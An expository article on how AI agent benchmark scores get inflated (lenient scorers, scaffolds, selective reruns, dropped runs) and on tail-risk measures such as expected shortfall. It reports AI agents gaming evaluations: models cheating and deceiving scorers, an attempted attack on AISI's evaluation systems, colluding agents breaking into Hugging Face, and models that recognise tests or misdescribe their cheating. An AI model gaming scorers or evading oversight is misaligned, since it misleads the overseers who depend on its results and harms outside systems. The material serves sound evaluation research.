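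Asking for confirmation less often isn't harmful in itself, since an agent that makes fewer mistakes needs less checking. To find out whether the agent does make fewer mistakes, the tester can restore the confirmation step and give both versions cases in which a large mistaken payment is likely. If the large mistaken payments stop and the pass rate on ordinary requests falls back, at least part of the higher score came from removing the check. If the restored step catches almost nothing, the agent has probably learned to avoid the mistakes.

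## Raising the score without making the agent safer

A developer can raise an agent's score without changing the agent by using a more lenient scorer, dropping awkward runs, repeating a test until it goes well, or choosing tasks that suit the agent. The agent can also find a way to get a high score without doing the task.

Scores can be too high without anyone cheating. In March 2026 METR published a correction to its curve fitting that lowered recent models' 50 percent time horizons by up to 20 percent. The mistake was unintentional, but it misled any buyer who relied on the old figures as much as rigging would have. The remedies are different, because extra checking tends to catch honest mistakes, while a person who wants a high score will look for whatever the checks miss.

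### Invented records and a near-perfect score

ComtradeBench is a test in which an agent collects trade statistics from a simulated data service. The service is designed to return temporary errors, duplicate records and rows of totals that don't belong in the data. The agent has to retry failed requests, fetch every page, remove the unwanted rows and submit the clean records with a summary of the submission and a log of its work. A program generates all the data from a seed number, so testers know exactly which records are correct.

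The original scorer did not use this. It awarded up to 100 points under six headings. For "correctness", it compared the number of records submitted with the number the agent claimed to have submitted. For "robustness", it gave credit if the log mentioned a retry. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) prepared three submissions for a task with 2,345 records, ran them through this scorer, and calculated each submission's F1 score against the correct records.

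| Submission | Original score | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct records | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| Invented records | 0.987 | 0.000 |
| No records | 0.648 | 0.000 |

In a related check, correct records scored 0.398 lower when the agent's summary contradicted them. An agent trained on this score would not be penalized for inventing data, as long as its records and summary agreed.

The researchers wrote the invented records themselves, so the result shows that agents could have exploited the scorer, not that any did. The flaw in the scorer was also an honest mistake. ComtradeBench was the team's own benchmark, and they had finalized its scorer and published a leaderboard before they suspected a problem.

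A scorer like this can also distort metrics that depend on the size of losses. Suppose refund agent B logs its million-dollar payment as a routine refund, and the scorer reads the log instead of the bank records. B's pass rate hardly changes, but its measured average loss falls from about $100 per task to $0.30. A company would gain nothing by switching from pass rates to average losses if it calculated the losses from the agent's own logs.

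Ground-truth scoring guards against invented results by comparing the agent's work with the known correct result. Most benchmarks seem to have something like it. Of the nine that Zhang and colleagues examined, only ComtradeBench relied entirely on form and the agent's self-report, although for five of the others they read the scorer's code without running it. One of those five, ToolBench, uses a language model to judge each run without correct answers for comparison, so a confidently invented result could pass there too.

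Ground-truth scoring also has gaps. On τ-bench, an agent that does nothing passes 5 of the 115 retail tasks, because those tasks require only that the database stay unchanged, with no particular message to the user. Scoring also misses anything the tester didn't think to check. An agent could delete somebody else's files, then submit a perfect set of trade records and still get an F1 score of 1.

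### A scaffold that does the model's work

ComtradeBench had a second defect that even a perfect scorer would not have fixed. Its original scaffold retried failed requests, fetched the pages, removed duplicates and totals, and submitted the result, so the model had little to do except fill in a template. Kimi and Claude, two leading models from different companies, both averaged 97.5 points out of 100, and a simple script with no language model averaged 96.8.

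The team then tested seven models on one task with each combination of scaffold and scorer. With the original scaffold, all seven submitted exactly the same data, so they tied at 0.987 on the original scorer and at 1.000 on the corrected one. When the models had to do the work themselves, their scores separated. Four of the seven did as follows:

| Model, without the scaffold's help | Original scorer | Ground truth (F1) |
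|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.523 | 0.000 |

The original scorer took points off GPT-5 for correct work and gave Llama more than half the points for submissions with no correct records. Fixing only the scorer would have left every model tied, and removing only the scaffold would have produced a misleading ranking.

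The tied scores were accurate for a company that planned to use the same scaffold, which could expect nearly perfect data from any of these models. The mistake is to credit the model for the score or assume it will do as well elsewhere. If a retailer tests refund agent B behind a payment system that rejects refunds above 500 dollars, B can't make its million-dollar mistake, so the test doesn't show whether B would make it if the retailer raised the limit. A vendor could exploit this by testing an agent with tight limits and selling it for use without them.

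Testers can guard against this by stating which decisions the scaffold makes and using the same scaffold for every model. But moving work from the scaffold to the model can distort scores in a new way. One ComtradeBench task required the model to write out 750 records, roughly 40,000 tokens, with a limit of 6,000 or 12,000. A flawless model could have scored at most 0.46, so the team left the task out. Llama's scores of zero have a similar cause. It retrieved about 83 percent of the records when the scaffold wrote the final file, but submitted an empty file when it had to write out the records itself.

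### Three horizons for one model

Testers also have to decide which runs count. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Depending on what METR did with these runs, it got very different horizons:

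| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that under this rule, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Excluding the runs with cheating removed all the data for several long tasks, which matter most for measuring a strong model's ability. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results and the general trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

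METR published all three figures and explained the differences. A developer free to pick the rule after seeing the results could have announced a horizon about 24 times as long as the standard one without misreporting any run.

The best rule depends partly on the purpose of the test. Treating cheating as failure is reasonable for someone who wants a job done properly, but it may be too strict for someone who wants to know the limits of a model's abilities, since a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Under all of these rules, a run in which the model peeks at an answer counts the same as one in which it damages another system.

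Dropping runs can change a measure of losses even more than it changes a pass rate. If a tester removes agent B's million-dollar payment from 10,000 runs as an "anomaly", the average loss falls by 99.7 percent while the pass rate hardly changes. The tester could have a good reason for removing it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave a model a cybersecurity task that was impossible because of a setup mistake. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually tried to attack AISI's own evaluation systems from a service on the open internet, which set off a security alert. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against less secure systems. Excluding faulty tasks makes sense when measuring skill, but here it would remove the run that gives the most evidence of danger. Testers can avoid this by leaving such a run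 out of the pass rate but keeping it in the record of harmful actions.

Publishing the exclusion rules before the test prevents a developer from choosing whichever rule gives the best score afterwards. These rules can be very specific. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes instructions for language models that review runs, with examples of what to include and exclude under each kind of cheating. METR flags suspicious runs with software and by hand, and several people check them before it changes any scores.

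These rules apply only to cheating that somebody detects. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's past tests and found that models had succeeded by cheating in at least 4.8 percent of runs on one internal cybersecurity benchmark. On two public benchmarks, each type of cheating they found occurred in 0.3 percent of runs or less. They present all these rates as lower bounds.

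Asking a model whether it cheated isn't enough to find out. Every model that AISI tested for cheating attempted it at least some of the time, and when asked afterwards, models described what they had done as wrong in less than half of cases. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. Some may have misunderstood the rules, and AISI uses the word "cheating" without assuming an intention to deceive. AISI also has people read the records of all the capability tests it publishes and knows of no successful cheating in those results, but it acknowledges that such checks may work less well on more capable models.

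### Testing again until nothing goes wrong

An agent with rare severe failures will often pass a test by luck, and a developer who tests it several times can report the lucky result. Suppose an agent has a severe failure in 1 of every 1,000 runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that a test of 500 runs includes no severe failure is

0.999^500 = 0.606

or about 61 percent. If the developer carries out three such tests, the chance that at least one of them is clean is

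1 − (1 − 0.606)³ = 0.939

or about 94 percent. Anyone who saw all 1,500 runs together would find no severe failure only about 22 percent of the time.

A safer agent that fails severely only once in 10,000 runs has a 95 percent chance of passing a single 500-run test. The more dangerous agent is almost as likely to produce a clean report if it gets three attempts. If both agents get one attempt, the safer one is about 1.6 times as likely to pass without a severe failure, so a clean report is modest evidence of safety. With three attempts each, that ratio falls to about 1.06, and a clean report is nearly worthless as evidence.

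This can happen without any plan to deceive. Three teams in a company might test the same agent, and only the team that sees no severe failures might think its result worth writing up. Or a developer might see a severe failure, change the agent and test it again, as developers should. If the change removes the cause, the old failure no longer counts against the agent. But if it prevents only the particular mistake that came up, the second test mostly gives the agent another chance to pass by luck.

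Ordinary pass rates also vary between runs of the same test. Zhang and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice on 15 τ-bench tasks with the same settings. Its pass rate rose from 73.3 percent to 86.7 percent because it passed two tasks it had failed the first time. They reported both results, but a developer who published only the second would have gained 13 percentage points by rerunning the test. This variation also makes other comparisons doubtful. In the same study, GPT-4o's pass rate on these tasks ranged from 40 to 66.7 percent across the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench, but some of that difference may be chance because each task was run only once per scaffold.

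A register of tests would make selective reporting harder. The developer would enter each test and its number of runs before starting, then publish every result. Outside testers can offer some of the same protection. METR, for example, adjusts its scaffold on a small set of tasks, then measures performance on a separate, larger set, with six runs per task, so it isn't tuning the scaffold to the tasks that determine the score.

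A register doesn't include tests that a company runs privately and never enters. Outside testers may also not be free to publish everything they find. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block risk conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR reports that OpenAI's review didn't change METR's conclusions, but cautions against treating the arrangement as formal oversight.

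Registration also can't fix a bad scorer. Zhang and colleagues registered a prediction that agents would do worse when faults in the data service became steadily more frequent than when the fault rate stayed constant at the same average. They would count the prediction as confirmed if it held for at least one leading reasoning model. With the original scorer, it held for GPT-5 by 0.011 points, but the effect disappeared when they scored the same runs against the correct records. Even a fully registered, honestly reported test of 500 runs still has a 61 percent chance of missing the severe failure.

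### Tasks a developer can prepare for

A developer can also raise a score by training on tasks similar to those in the test. The critic who counted only 14 tasks of one to four hours in METR's original suite argued that having so few made time horizons easy to game. Most of those tasks came from a collection that had published a short description of each one, and many were cybersecurity contests or exercises in training machine-learning models. A company could commission similar practice material, and one or two extra successes among the 14 would noticeably lengthen the horizon.

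He didn't accuse any company of doing this. He noted that OpenAI had openly targeted such skills in its coding models, but said AI companies probably had reasons for this other than METR's chart, so they might raise their results on it without trying to. In that case the model really has improved at such tasks, but it would be a mistake to assume it has improved as much at everything else.

He also doubted that horizons add much to ordinary pass rates. He reproduced almost the same upward trend using only each model's overall pass rate and the lengths of the tasks. He suspected that METR's choice of curve made steady exponential growth nearly inevitable. Several people disagreed. A METR employee, speaking for himself, replied that many other curves give the same trend. Another reader pointed out that the rate of growth depends on when new models solve more tasks, which no choice of curve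 can determine. A third removed the very short tasks and found that success still declined with task length at almost the same rate, although length now explained only about half of the variation instead of 83 percent.

These replies are convincing about the trend, but they don't address the objection about training. One person who defended the trend agreed that individual measurements are noisy and easy to game. METR has since enlarged the suite, increasing the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, so a single long task should now have less influence.

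Keeping tasks hidden is the usual safeguard, but METR publishes about 15 percent of its tasks and asks that nobody train on them. When METR recalculated its 50 percent horizons without the public tasks, most models' results changed by no more than 10 percent. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. A few public AI research tasks accounted for almost all of the drop. Opus 4.6 passed every run of one task that its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had always failed.

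We would expect this pattern if Anthropic had trained on those tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not, and METR thinks the successes are probably genuine, because Opus 4.6 also does unusually well on other tasks that involve improving a program's or model's performance. METR takes the drop as a sign of how much a few tasks can affect the score. We can't tell from the scores alone whether a model was deliberately prepared for the test or has a real strength that happens to match it.

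Keeping tasks hidden takes continual effort, because a tester has to send each task to whichever company runs the model. For openly available models, METR looks for a provider that keeps no data. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes like those in τ-bench's airline tasks. Even a hidden test can omit the dangerous cases. If every request in a secret refund test is for less than 100 dollars, B may score very well, and the test will not reveal B's million-dollar payment.

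### Agents that recognise a test

Even a sound test measures only how an agent behaves during the test. If refund agent B could tell tests from real requests, it might ask for confirmation during the test and skip it afterwards. Its test results would then match agent A's behaviour, even though the retailer was using agent B.

Models sometimes recognise evaluations. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment, but this doesn't mean that the model behaved better because it was being tested. It cheated fairly openly, which METR found partly reassuring because it suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more worrying behaviour. METR would be more concerned if later models showed far less misconduct, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

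An agent that takes its scorer into account can also do harm outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited a team from METR to investigate. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the team found that around 1,200 agents had worked together to cheat on the test, which included some impossible problems. The agents were trying to get the automated scorer to accept false solutions, and the break-in was part of their effort to learn how it worked.

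The agents' instructions didn't ask for any of this, and a score based on solved problems would not include the harm to Hugging Face. Gaming the measurement was itself a severe failure in this case because it led to the break-in, yet the same behaviour would have raised the agents' score if it had fooled the scorer.

METR's three investigators had too much material to read by hand in the time available, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. They found AI agents unreliable at this kind of investigation. They didn't catch Sol lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

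Testers can make evaluations more like real work, isolate them more securely and compare an agent's behaviour in tests with records of its actual use. The comparison is the most direct way to check whether an agent behaves differently when tested, but outsiders can seldom make it. METR argues that a conventional test before release cannot establish whether a model has merely become better at evading monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

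## Measures that count how bad the worst failures are

An honest scorer and a registered test make a pass rate more trustworthy, but it still counts a million-dollar payment and an unfinished refund as one failure each. Average loss does account for the size of each loss, but it spreads refund agent B's million dollars over 10,000 runs, so B scores the same as an agent that loses 100 dollars on every run. Finance and safety engineering have measures that focus on the worst outcomes, and researchers have begun to apply some of them to AI.

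### Averaging the worst runs

Expected shortfall is the average loss over a stated worst fraction of runs. In 10,000 runs, the 99 percent expected shortfall is the average of the 100 largest losses. For agent A these are all 10 dollars, so its expected shortfall is 10 dollars. Agent B's are one loss of a million dollars and 99 losses of 10 dollars, which gives

(1,000,000 + 99 × 10) / 100 = 10,009.90 dollars

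or about 10,010. Both agents have a 99th percentile loss of 10 dollars. If B's large payment grew to a billion dollars, its percentile loss would stay the same and its expected shortfall would rise to about 10 million.

The figure for B depends heavily on the fraction:

| Worst fraction of runs | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| All runs (the average loss) | 0.50 dollars | 100 dollars |
| 5% | 10 dollars | 2,006 dollars |
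| 2.5% | 10 dollars | 4,010 dollars |
| 1% | 10 dollars | 10,010 dollars |
| 0.1% | 10 dollars | 100,009 dollars |
| 0.01% | 10 dollars | 1,000,000 dollars |

A smaller fraction makes the large payment stand out more but leaves fewer runs to average, and the last row uses only one run out of 10,000.

Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, give a general definition. Written for losses, it is

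ES_α = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ q_p dp, for p from α to 1

where q_p is the percentile loss at p. Expected shortfall is therefore the average of every percentile loss beyond the chosen level.

Shorter definitions can give the wrong result when many runs have the same loss, as they do for the refund agents. Some papers average all losses at or above the percentile. B has 300 losses of at least 10 dollars, so this gives 3,343 dollars instead of 10,010. *The market risk framework in brief* (2019), from the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, describes an average of the losses that exceed the percentile. Taken literally, that gives a million dollars for B and nothing to average for A. Acerbi and Tasche's definition avoids the problem by counting only enough of the tied losses to fill the worst 1 percent.

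Rockafellar and Uryasev found another way to write expected shortfall, which Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017), in *RAIL*, used to train simulated robots:

ES_α = the minimum over v of { v + E[max(L − v, 0)] / (1 − α) }

Here v is a trial threshold, and the second term is the average amount by which losses exceed it, divided by the worst fraction. For B at 99 percent, a threshold of 0 gives 10,029.90 dollars, a threshold of 10 gives 10,009.90 and a threshold of 20 gives 10,019.80. The minimum, 10,009.90 dollars, is the expected shortfall, and it occurs at B's 99th percentile loss of 10 dollars, so one calculation produces both figures. Once v is fixed, the formula is also an ordinary average, which training methods can reduce in small steps.

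### Coherence

Acerbi and Tasche recommend expected shortfall partly because it is coherent, meaning that it meets four requirements. For losses, these are:

- If one agent never loses more than another in the same circumstances, its risk is no higher.
- The risk of two agents together is at most the sum of their separate risks.
- Multiplying every loss by a positive number multiplies the risk by that number.
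- Adding a fixed amount to every loss adds that amount to the risk.

Percentile loss fails the second requirement, subadditivity, as the earlier example showed with two independent agents that each had a 0.9 percent chance of losing a million dollars in a day. Each agent's 99 percent expected shortfall is 900,000 dollars, because it loses the million on nine tenths of its worst 1 percent of days. The pair's expected shortfall is 1,008,100 dollars, well below the 1.8 million sum of their separate figures.

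Over 10,000 days, the first agent's losses on the pair's 100 worst days can't add up to more than its losses on its own 100 worst days, and the same is true of the second agent. The pair's average loss over its 100 worst days therefore can't exceed the sum of the two agents' average losses over their own 100 worst days.

This gives a company a limit it can rely on even when agents fail together. Two copies of the same model may make the same mistake on the same day, so their combined risk can be as high as the sum of their separate risks. If a company keeps each of 20 agents below an expected shortfall of 50,000 dollars a day, the expected shortfall for all 20 together is at most a million dollars a day.

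The limit can also be very loose. Adding up B's expected shortfall over 10,000 runs gives a limit of about 100 million dollars a day. If B's large payments are independent, the 99 percent expected shortfall of its daily loss is about 4.4 million dollars, because B seldom makes more than five such payments in a day. The corresponding figure for A is about 5,600 dollars.

Acerbi and Tasche regard coherence as part of what "risk" means, and say that using an incoherent measure is like measuring temperature with a barometer. But the third requirement is debatable for catastrophic failures. A retailer with $500,000 in the bank can survive a loss of $400,000 but not one of $800,000, so the second loss is more than twice as bad. Expected shortfall can reflect this only if the loss scale already counts the second loss as more than twice as bad.

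### Checking a forecast of expected shortfall

Suppose a vendor and a competitor make different forecasts of the average loss from the vendor's agent, and the retailer wants to know which is closer. The retailer can penalise each forecast by the squared difference between it and every loss that follows. Over many runs, the true average gets the smallest total penalty. Statisticians call a measure elicitable if some penalty of this kind is smallest, on average, only for the true value. Averages are elicitable, and so are percentiles except in special cases. Tilmann Gneiting proved in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) that expected shortfall is not elicitable.

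*What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) summarises his argument, which depends on what happens when losses from two sources are mixed. Suppose one agent loses 10,000 dollars on every run, and another loses a million dollars once in 10,000 runs and nothing otherwise. Both have a 99 percent expected shortfall of 10,000 dollars. If a company sends each request to one of them at random, the 200 largest losses in 20,000 requests are on average one of a million dollars and 199 of 10,000, so the mixture's expected shortfall is 14,950 dollars.

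If a suitable penalty existed, a forecast of 10,000 would get the lowest average penalty for each agent alone. The average penalty for the mixture is halfway between the penalties for the two agents, so 10,000 would also get the lowest average penalty there. But the true value for the mixture is 14,950, so no penalty can be lowest on average at the true value in all three cases.

*On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) explains that this makes it impossible to identify the best of several such forecasts by comparing their errors, whatever the error formula. Gneiting suggested that this might partly explain why researchers had published so little on evaluating forecasts of expected shortfall.

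*Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (Fissler and Ziegel, 2015) proves that expected shortfall and the percentile loss are elicitable as a pair, under mild conditions. A forecaster states both numbers and receives a single penalty based on both. The earlier argument doesn't apply to the pair, because the two agents have the same expected shortfall but different 99th percentile losses, 10,000 dollars for the first and zero for the second, so their forecasts differ.

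Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, point out that elicitability matters for comparing forecasts but not for testing whether one forecast is correct. They argue that comparison is often more useful. In their simulations of 250 trading days, the traditional tests tended to accept a crude model that ignored available information, even when a better one existed. They suggest requiring a bank to show that its model beats a standard one, as a drug company must show that its treatment works. A retailer could similarly require a vendor's forecast to beat a simple default forecast.

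*Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) proposes an indirect check that tests several percentile losses at once. This can work well when losses grow gradually towards the extreme, but it would be a poor test of agent B. Agent B's losses at the 99th, 99.25th, 99.5th and 99.75th percentiles are all 10 dollars, so a forecast that left out the million-dollar payments would pass.

Expected shortfall is hard to check, which is a real disadvantage, but that doesn't make percentile loss a better measure of catastrophic failures. A retailer could confirm very accurately that B's 99th percentile loss is 10 dollars and learn nothing about the large payment. The shortage of data is a bigger obstacle than the choice of penalty for comparing forecasts, because 250 runs of agent B will include no large payment about 97.5 percent of the time.

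### Why bank regulators changed their measure

The Basel Committee's 1996 rules let banks use their own models of value at risk, or percentile loss, to calculate how much capital they needed against trading losses. That capital was too small to absorb the losses in the 2008 financial crisis. The Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) lists several faults in the old approach, including that it "incentivised banks to take on tail risk". The Committee proposed replacing the 99 percent value at risk with a 97.5 percent expected shortfall, and adopted the change in its January 2016 standard.

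The Committee chose 97.5 percent to keep the amount of risk covered broadly the same. For normally distributed losses, the 99th percentile is 2.33 standard deviations above the average and the 97.5 percent expected shortfall is 2.34, so the change makes little difference. It can matter much more for other distributions. Refund agent A's figure is 10 dollars under either rule, while agent B's rises from 10 dollars to about 4,010. The Committee also expected the lower percentage to give more stable results and often less sensitivity to extreme outliers, because it averages over more of the distribution.

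Banks had also fed their models data from calm markets, so the Committee proposed in 2013 that they calculate expected shortfall for the most severe 12 months in a record going back at least to 2005. An equivalent test for an agent would measure its losses under the worst conditions it is likely to meet, such as ambiguous tool errors or requests from impostors.

Risk.net's *In-depth introduction* reports that regulators wanted to set banks' capital requirements by expected shortfall but keep checking banks' models against value at risk, a percentile measure. Some observers found this combination odd.

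### Weighting every percentile, and the worst of k runs

Expected shortfall gives equal weight to every run in the worst fraction. Suppose a third refund agent, C, loses 10,009.90 dollars on 100 of every 10,000 runs and nothing on the rest. C has the same 99 percent expected shortfall as B, yet a company that can afford to lose 10,000 dollars but not a million should see a large difference between them.

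Spectral measures can tell them apart by giving different weights to different parts of the distribution. Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, defines such a measure, written here for losses, as

M = ∫ w(p) q_p dp, for p from 0 to 1

where w(p) is the weight on the percentile loss at p. He proved that the measure is coherent exactly when no weight is negative, the weights add up to one, and worse outcomes never get less weight than better ones. Average loss gives every percentile the same weight. The 99 percent expected shortfall gives equal weight to everything beyond the 99th percentile and none to the rest. Percentile loss puts all its weight on one point and none on the worse outcomes beyond it, which breaks the last condition.

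A tester could separate B from C by averaging two figures, the expected shortfall over the worst 1 percent of runs and the expected shortfall over the worst 0.01 percent. C's result is still 10,010 dollars, but B's is about 505,000. Acerbi emphasises that financial theory doesn't single out any one set of weights, and that investors can choose according to their attitude to risk. Two testers can therefore both use coherent measures and disagree about which agent is worse. For example, an agent that loses 200 dollars on every run is worse than B by average loss but much better by expected shortfall.

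Reporting the largest loss puts all the emphasis on a single run. It needs no choice of weights and is easy to explain, but the result depends on how many runs the tester carries out:

| Number of runs | Chance that A's largest loss is 10 dollars | Chance that B's largest loss is 1,000,000 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
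| 50,000 | over 99.9% | 99% |

A developer who runs more tests tends to report a higher largest loss for the same agent. The largest loss also doesn't reflect how often it occurs, so an agent that makes a million-dollar payment every hundred runs has the same worst case as B.

Fixing the number of runs makes results comparable. The worst-of-k loss is the largest loss in k runs, averaged over many such groups. For k = 100, it is 9.94 dollars for A and about 9,960 for B, close to their 99 percent expected shortfalls. The resemblance isn't a coincidence, because the average worst of k independent runs is a spectral measure with weights

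w(p) = k × p^(k−1)

These weights rise steadily towards the worst outcomes, so the measure is coherent. It may also be easier to explain to a buyer, who can read it as the typical worst outcome in a hundred refunds.

### Tail measures in tests of language models

Zhang and colleagues used several of these measures on ComtradeBench, the trade-data test whose scorer they had repaired. Eight models did five tasks without the scaffold's help, ten times each. Each run got an F1 score from 0 to 1, so the tail consists of the lowest scores. The two models with the most informative results were:

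| Measure | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.930 | 0.924 |
| Average of the worst fifth of runs | 0.720 | 0.799 |
| Worst run | 0.00 | 0.787 |
| Runs that scored at least 0.9 | 72% | 60% |

The averages differ by only 0.006, but Haiku, the smaller model, leads by 0.079 on the worst fifth. With a success threshold of 0.9, GPT-5 is ahead again. A company that needs nearly perfect records most of the time might choose GPT-5, while one that can't tolerate a useless submission might choose Haiku.

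The difference in the worst fifth depends on very little data. GPT-5's ten worst runs add up to 7.2 and include a score of zero. Almost certainly only one run scored zero, because if two had, the other eight would have averaged 0.9, and all ten scored below 0.9. If that run had scored about as well as the other nine, the average of GPT-5's worst fifth would have been about 0.80 or slightly higher, and Haiku's advantage would have disappeared.

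GPT-4o's poor runs are more common. It ranks fifth by average score, at 0.805, and its worst run scored zero. On the task with duplicate records, it tended to get everything right or nothing right. Zhang and colleagues ran the model 30 more times and found the reason. It sometimes began by requesting page 0 from the data service, which does not exist. It then tried another page number in all 14 successful runs and in none of the 16 failed runs. A developer who looked only at the average would have had no reason to search for this fault, which should be fairly simple to correct.

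Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, made expected shortfall their main measure of harmful answers. They gave 11 language models 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three language models judged each answer from 0 to 1 for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and factual unreliability. The team combined the four ratings h₁ to h₄ into a harm score

H = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄)

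and then took −log(1 − H) as the loss. They compared the models by the average loss over the worst 5 percent of prompts, or about 45 of them.

The logarithm separates models whose worst answers would otherwise look almost equally bad. Ten of the 11 models have an expected shortfall between 0.96 and 1.00 without it, and between 3.5 and 8.4 with it. But each tenfold reduction in the distance between H and 1 adds 2.3 to the loss, regardless of how much that reduction matters to a person reading the answer.

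Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower average loss than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.45 compared with 0.46) but a higher expected shortfall (3.78 compared with 3.50). Abhishek and colleagues treat such cases as evidence that averages hide the worst behaviour, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro are the only models whose ranks differ between the two measures. The paper's main results also don't support its claim that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in the tail. In those results, models with averages within 10 percent of each other differ by at most about 13 percent in expected shortfall.

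Neither experiment measured catastrophic failures. A zero on ComtradeBench means that the model submitted no correct records, and a model that also deleted the database would get the same score. SHARP's harm ratings are judgments by language models, two of which were also among the models tested, and Abhishek and colleagues warn that the ratings do not estimate real-world harm. Expected shortfall can show differences that an average hides, but only in the quantity being scored.

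### Severity scores

The Princeton safety score tries to measure harm more directly. Rabanser and colleagues define it as

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation) × (average severity of a violation)

with their weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 for low, medium and high severity. If a run has several violations, only the worst one counts.

Consider one agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1 percent of its runs and another that commits a low-severity violation in 4 percent. Their scores are

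1 − 0.01 × 1.0 = 0.99
1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99

The first agent might be deleting customers' records while the second sends them badly formatted receipts. The formula scores both agents the same because multiplying the probability of a violation by the average severity of violations gives the average severity over all runs, counting runs without a violation as zero. Rabanser and colleagues trace the formula to Kaplan and Garrick, who actually rejected multiplying probability by consequence.

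With the severity grades used earlier for the refund agents, A scores 0.9875 and B scores 0.9924, so the score again ranks them in the wrong order. Unlike the pass rate, though, it changes when a failure moves to a higher severity grade.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent might behave safely 99 percent of the time and do catastrophic harm in the other 1 percent. Suppose such an agent scores 0.80 on each of the three dimensions that the overall score averages. Adding its safety score of 0.99 as a fourth would give it 0.8475, while an otherwise identical agent with a perfect safety record would get 0.85, a difference few buyers would notice. The researchers instead treat any decline in the safety metrics separately, like a breach of a hard constraint.

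This is sensible, but the same objection applies to the safety score itself, which is 0.99 for 99 safe runs and one catastrophic run. A tester could avoid the problem by listing the number of violations at each grade. A buyer could then see what the score doesn't show, that A had 500 low violations and no high ones, while B had 299 low and one high.

### Frequency-severity curves and hard limits

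A list of counts by grade is a rough version of the curve that Kaplan and Garrick recommended, which gives the frequency of losses of at least each size. Engineers who assess dams and chemical plants often draw such curves for deaths, and some regulators add a limit line that allows severe accidents less often than mild ones. A retailer could do the same for refunds by allowing a loss of at least x dollars in no more than 1 of every x runs:

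| Losses per 10,000 runs | Agent A | Agent B | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 dollars | 500 | 300 | 1,000 |
| At least 1,000 dollars | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| At least 100,000 dollars | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| At least 1,000,000 dollars | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |

B has fewer small losses than A but exceeds the limit for every amount between $10,000 and $1 million, by a factor of 100 at $1 million. The table shows both facts without requiring a judgment about how many small losses equal a large one. The limit line makes that judgment explicit, so anyone can dispute it.

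*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) plots a similar curve for AI agents. It uses a risk scorer to rate each step an agent takes, then shows how high the worst steps score at each small probability. The curve rises steeply at the smallest probabilities with existing methods, but stays low with the paper's own method for all four language models tested. The curves show how risky the steps looked to the scorer, which may differ from the harm they would do.

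Comparing whole curves is harder than comparing single numbers, and two curves that cross don't produce a ranking. A simpler option is to name the events that matter most and limit how often each may happen. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes CCPO, a method that chooses the cheapest way to deploy an agent while meeting a reliability threshold and a bound on catastrophic failures. CCPO can reject an option that meets every ordinary performance target. Abhishek and colleagues suggest using expected shortfall similarly, to exclude models above a chosen level instead of ranking them all. A limit of 4 in their units would leave five of the 11 models.

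If the retailer allows at most one loss above 100,000 dollars per million runs, it must reject B, which has 100 such losses per million. But it can't apply the limit without knowing B's rate, and nine in ten tests of 1,000 runs would show no such loss.

It can also enforce a limit instead of measuring compliance. Pan and colleagues recommend giving an agent a list of permitted tools and forbidden actions, backed by independent checks that the agent cannot waive. They advise specifying the agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting its authority like that of an untrusted account. If the payment system sends every refund above 500 dollars to a member of staff, B's million-dollar mistake becomes another task that costs 10 dollars to finish. B then loses 3,000 dollars per 10,000 tasks and A loses 5,000, so B is the better choice, apart from the extra work on genuine large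 refunds.

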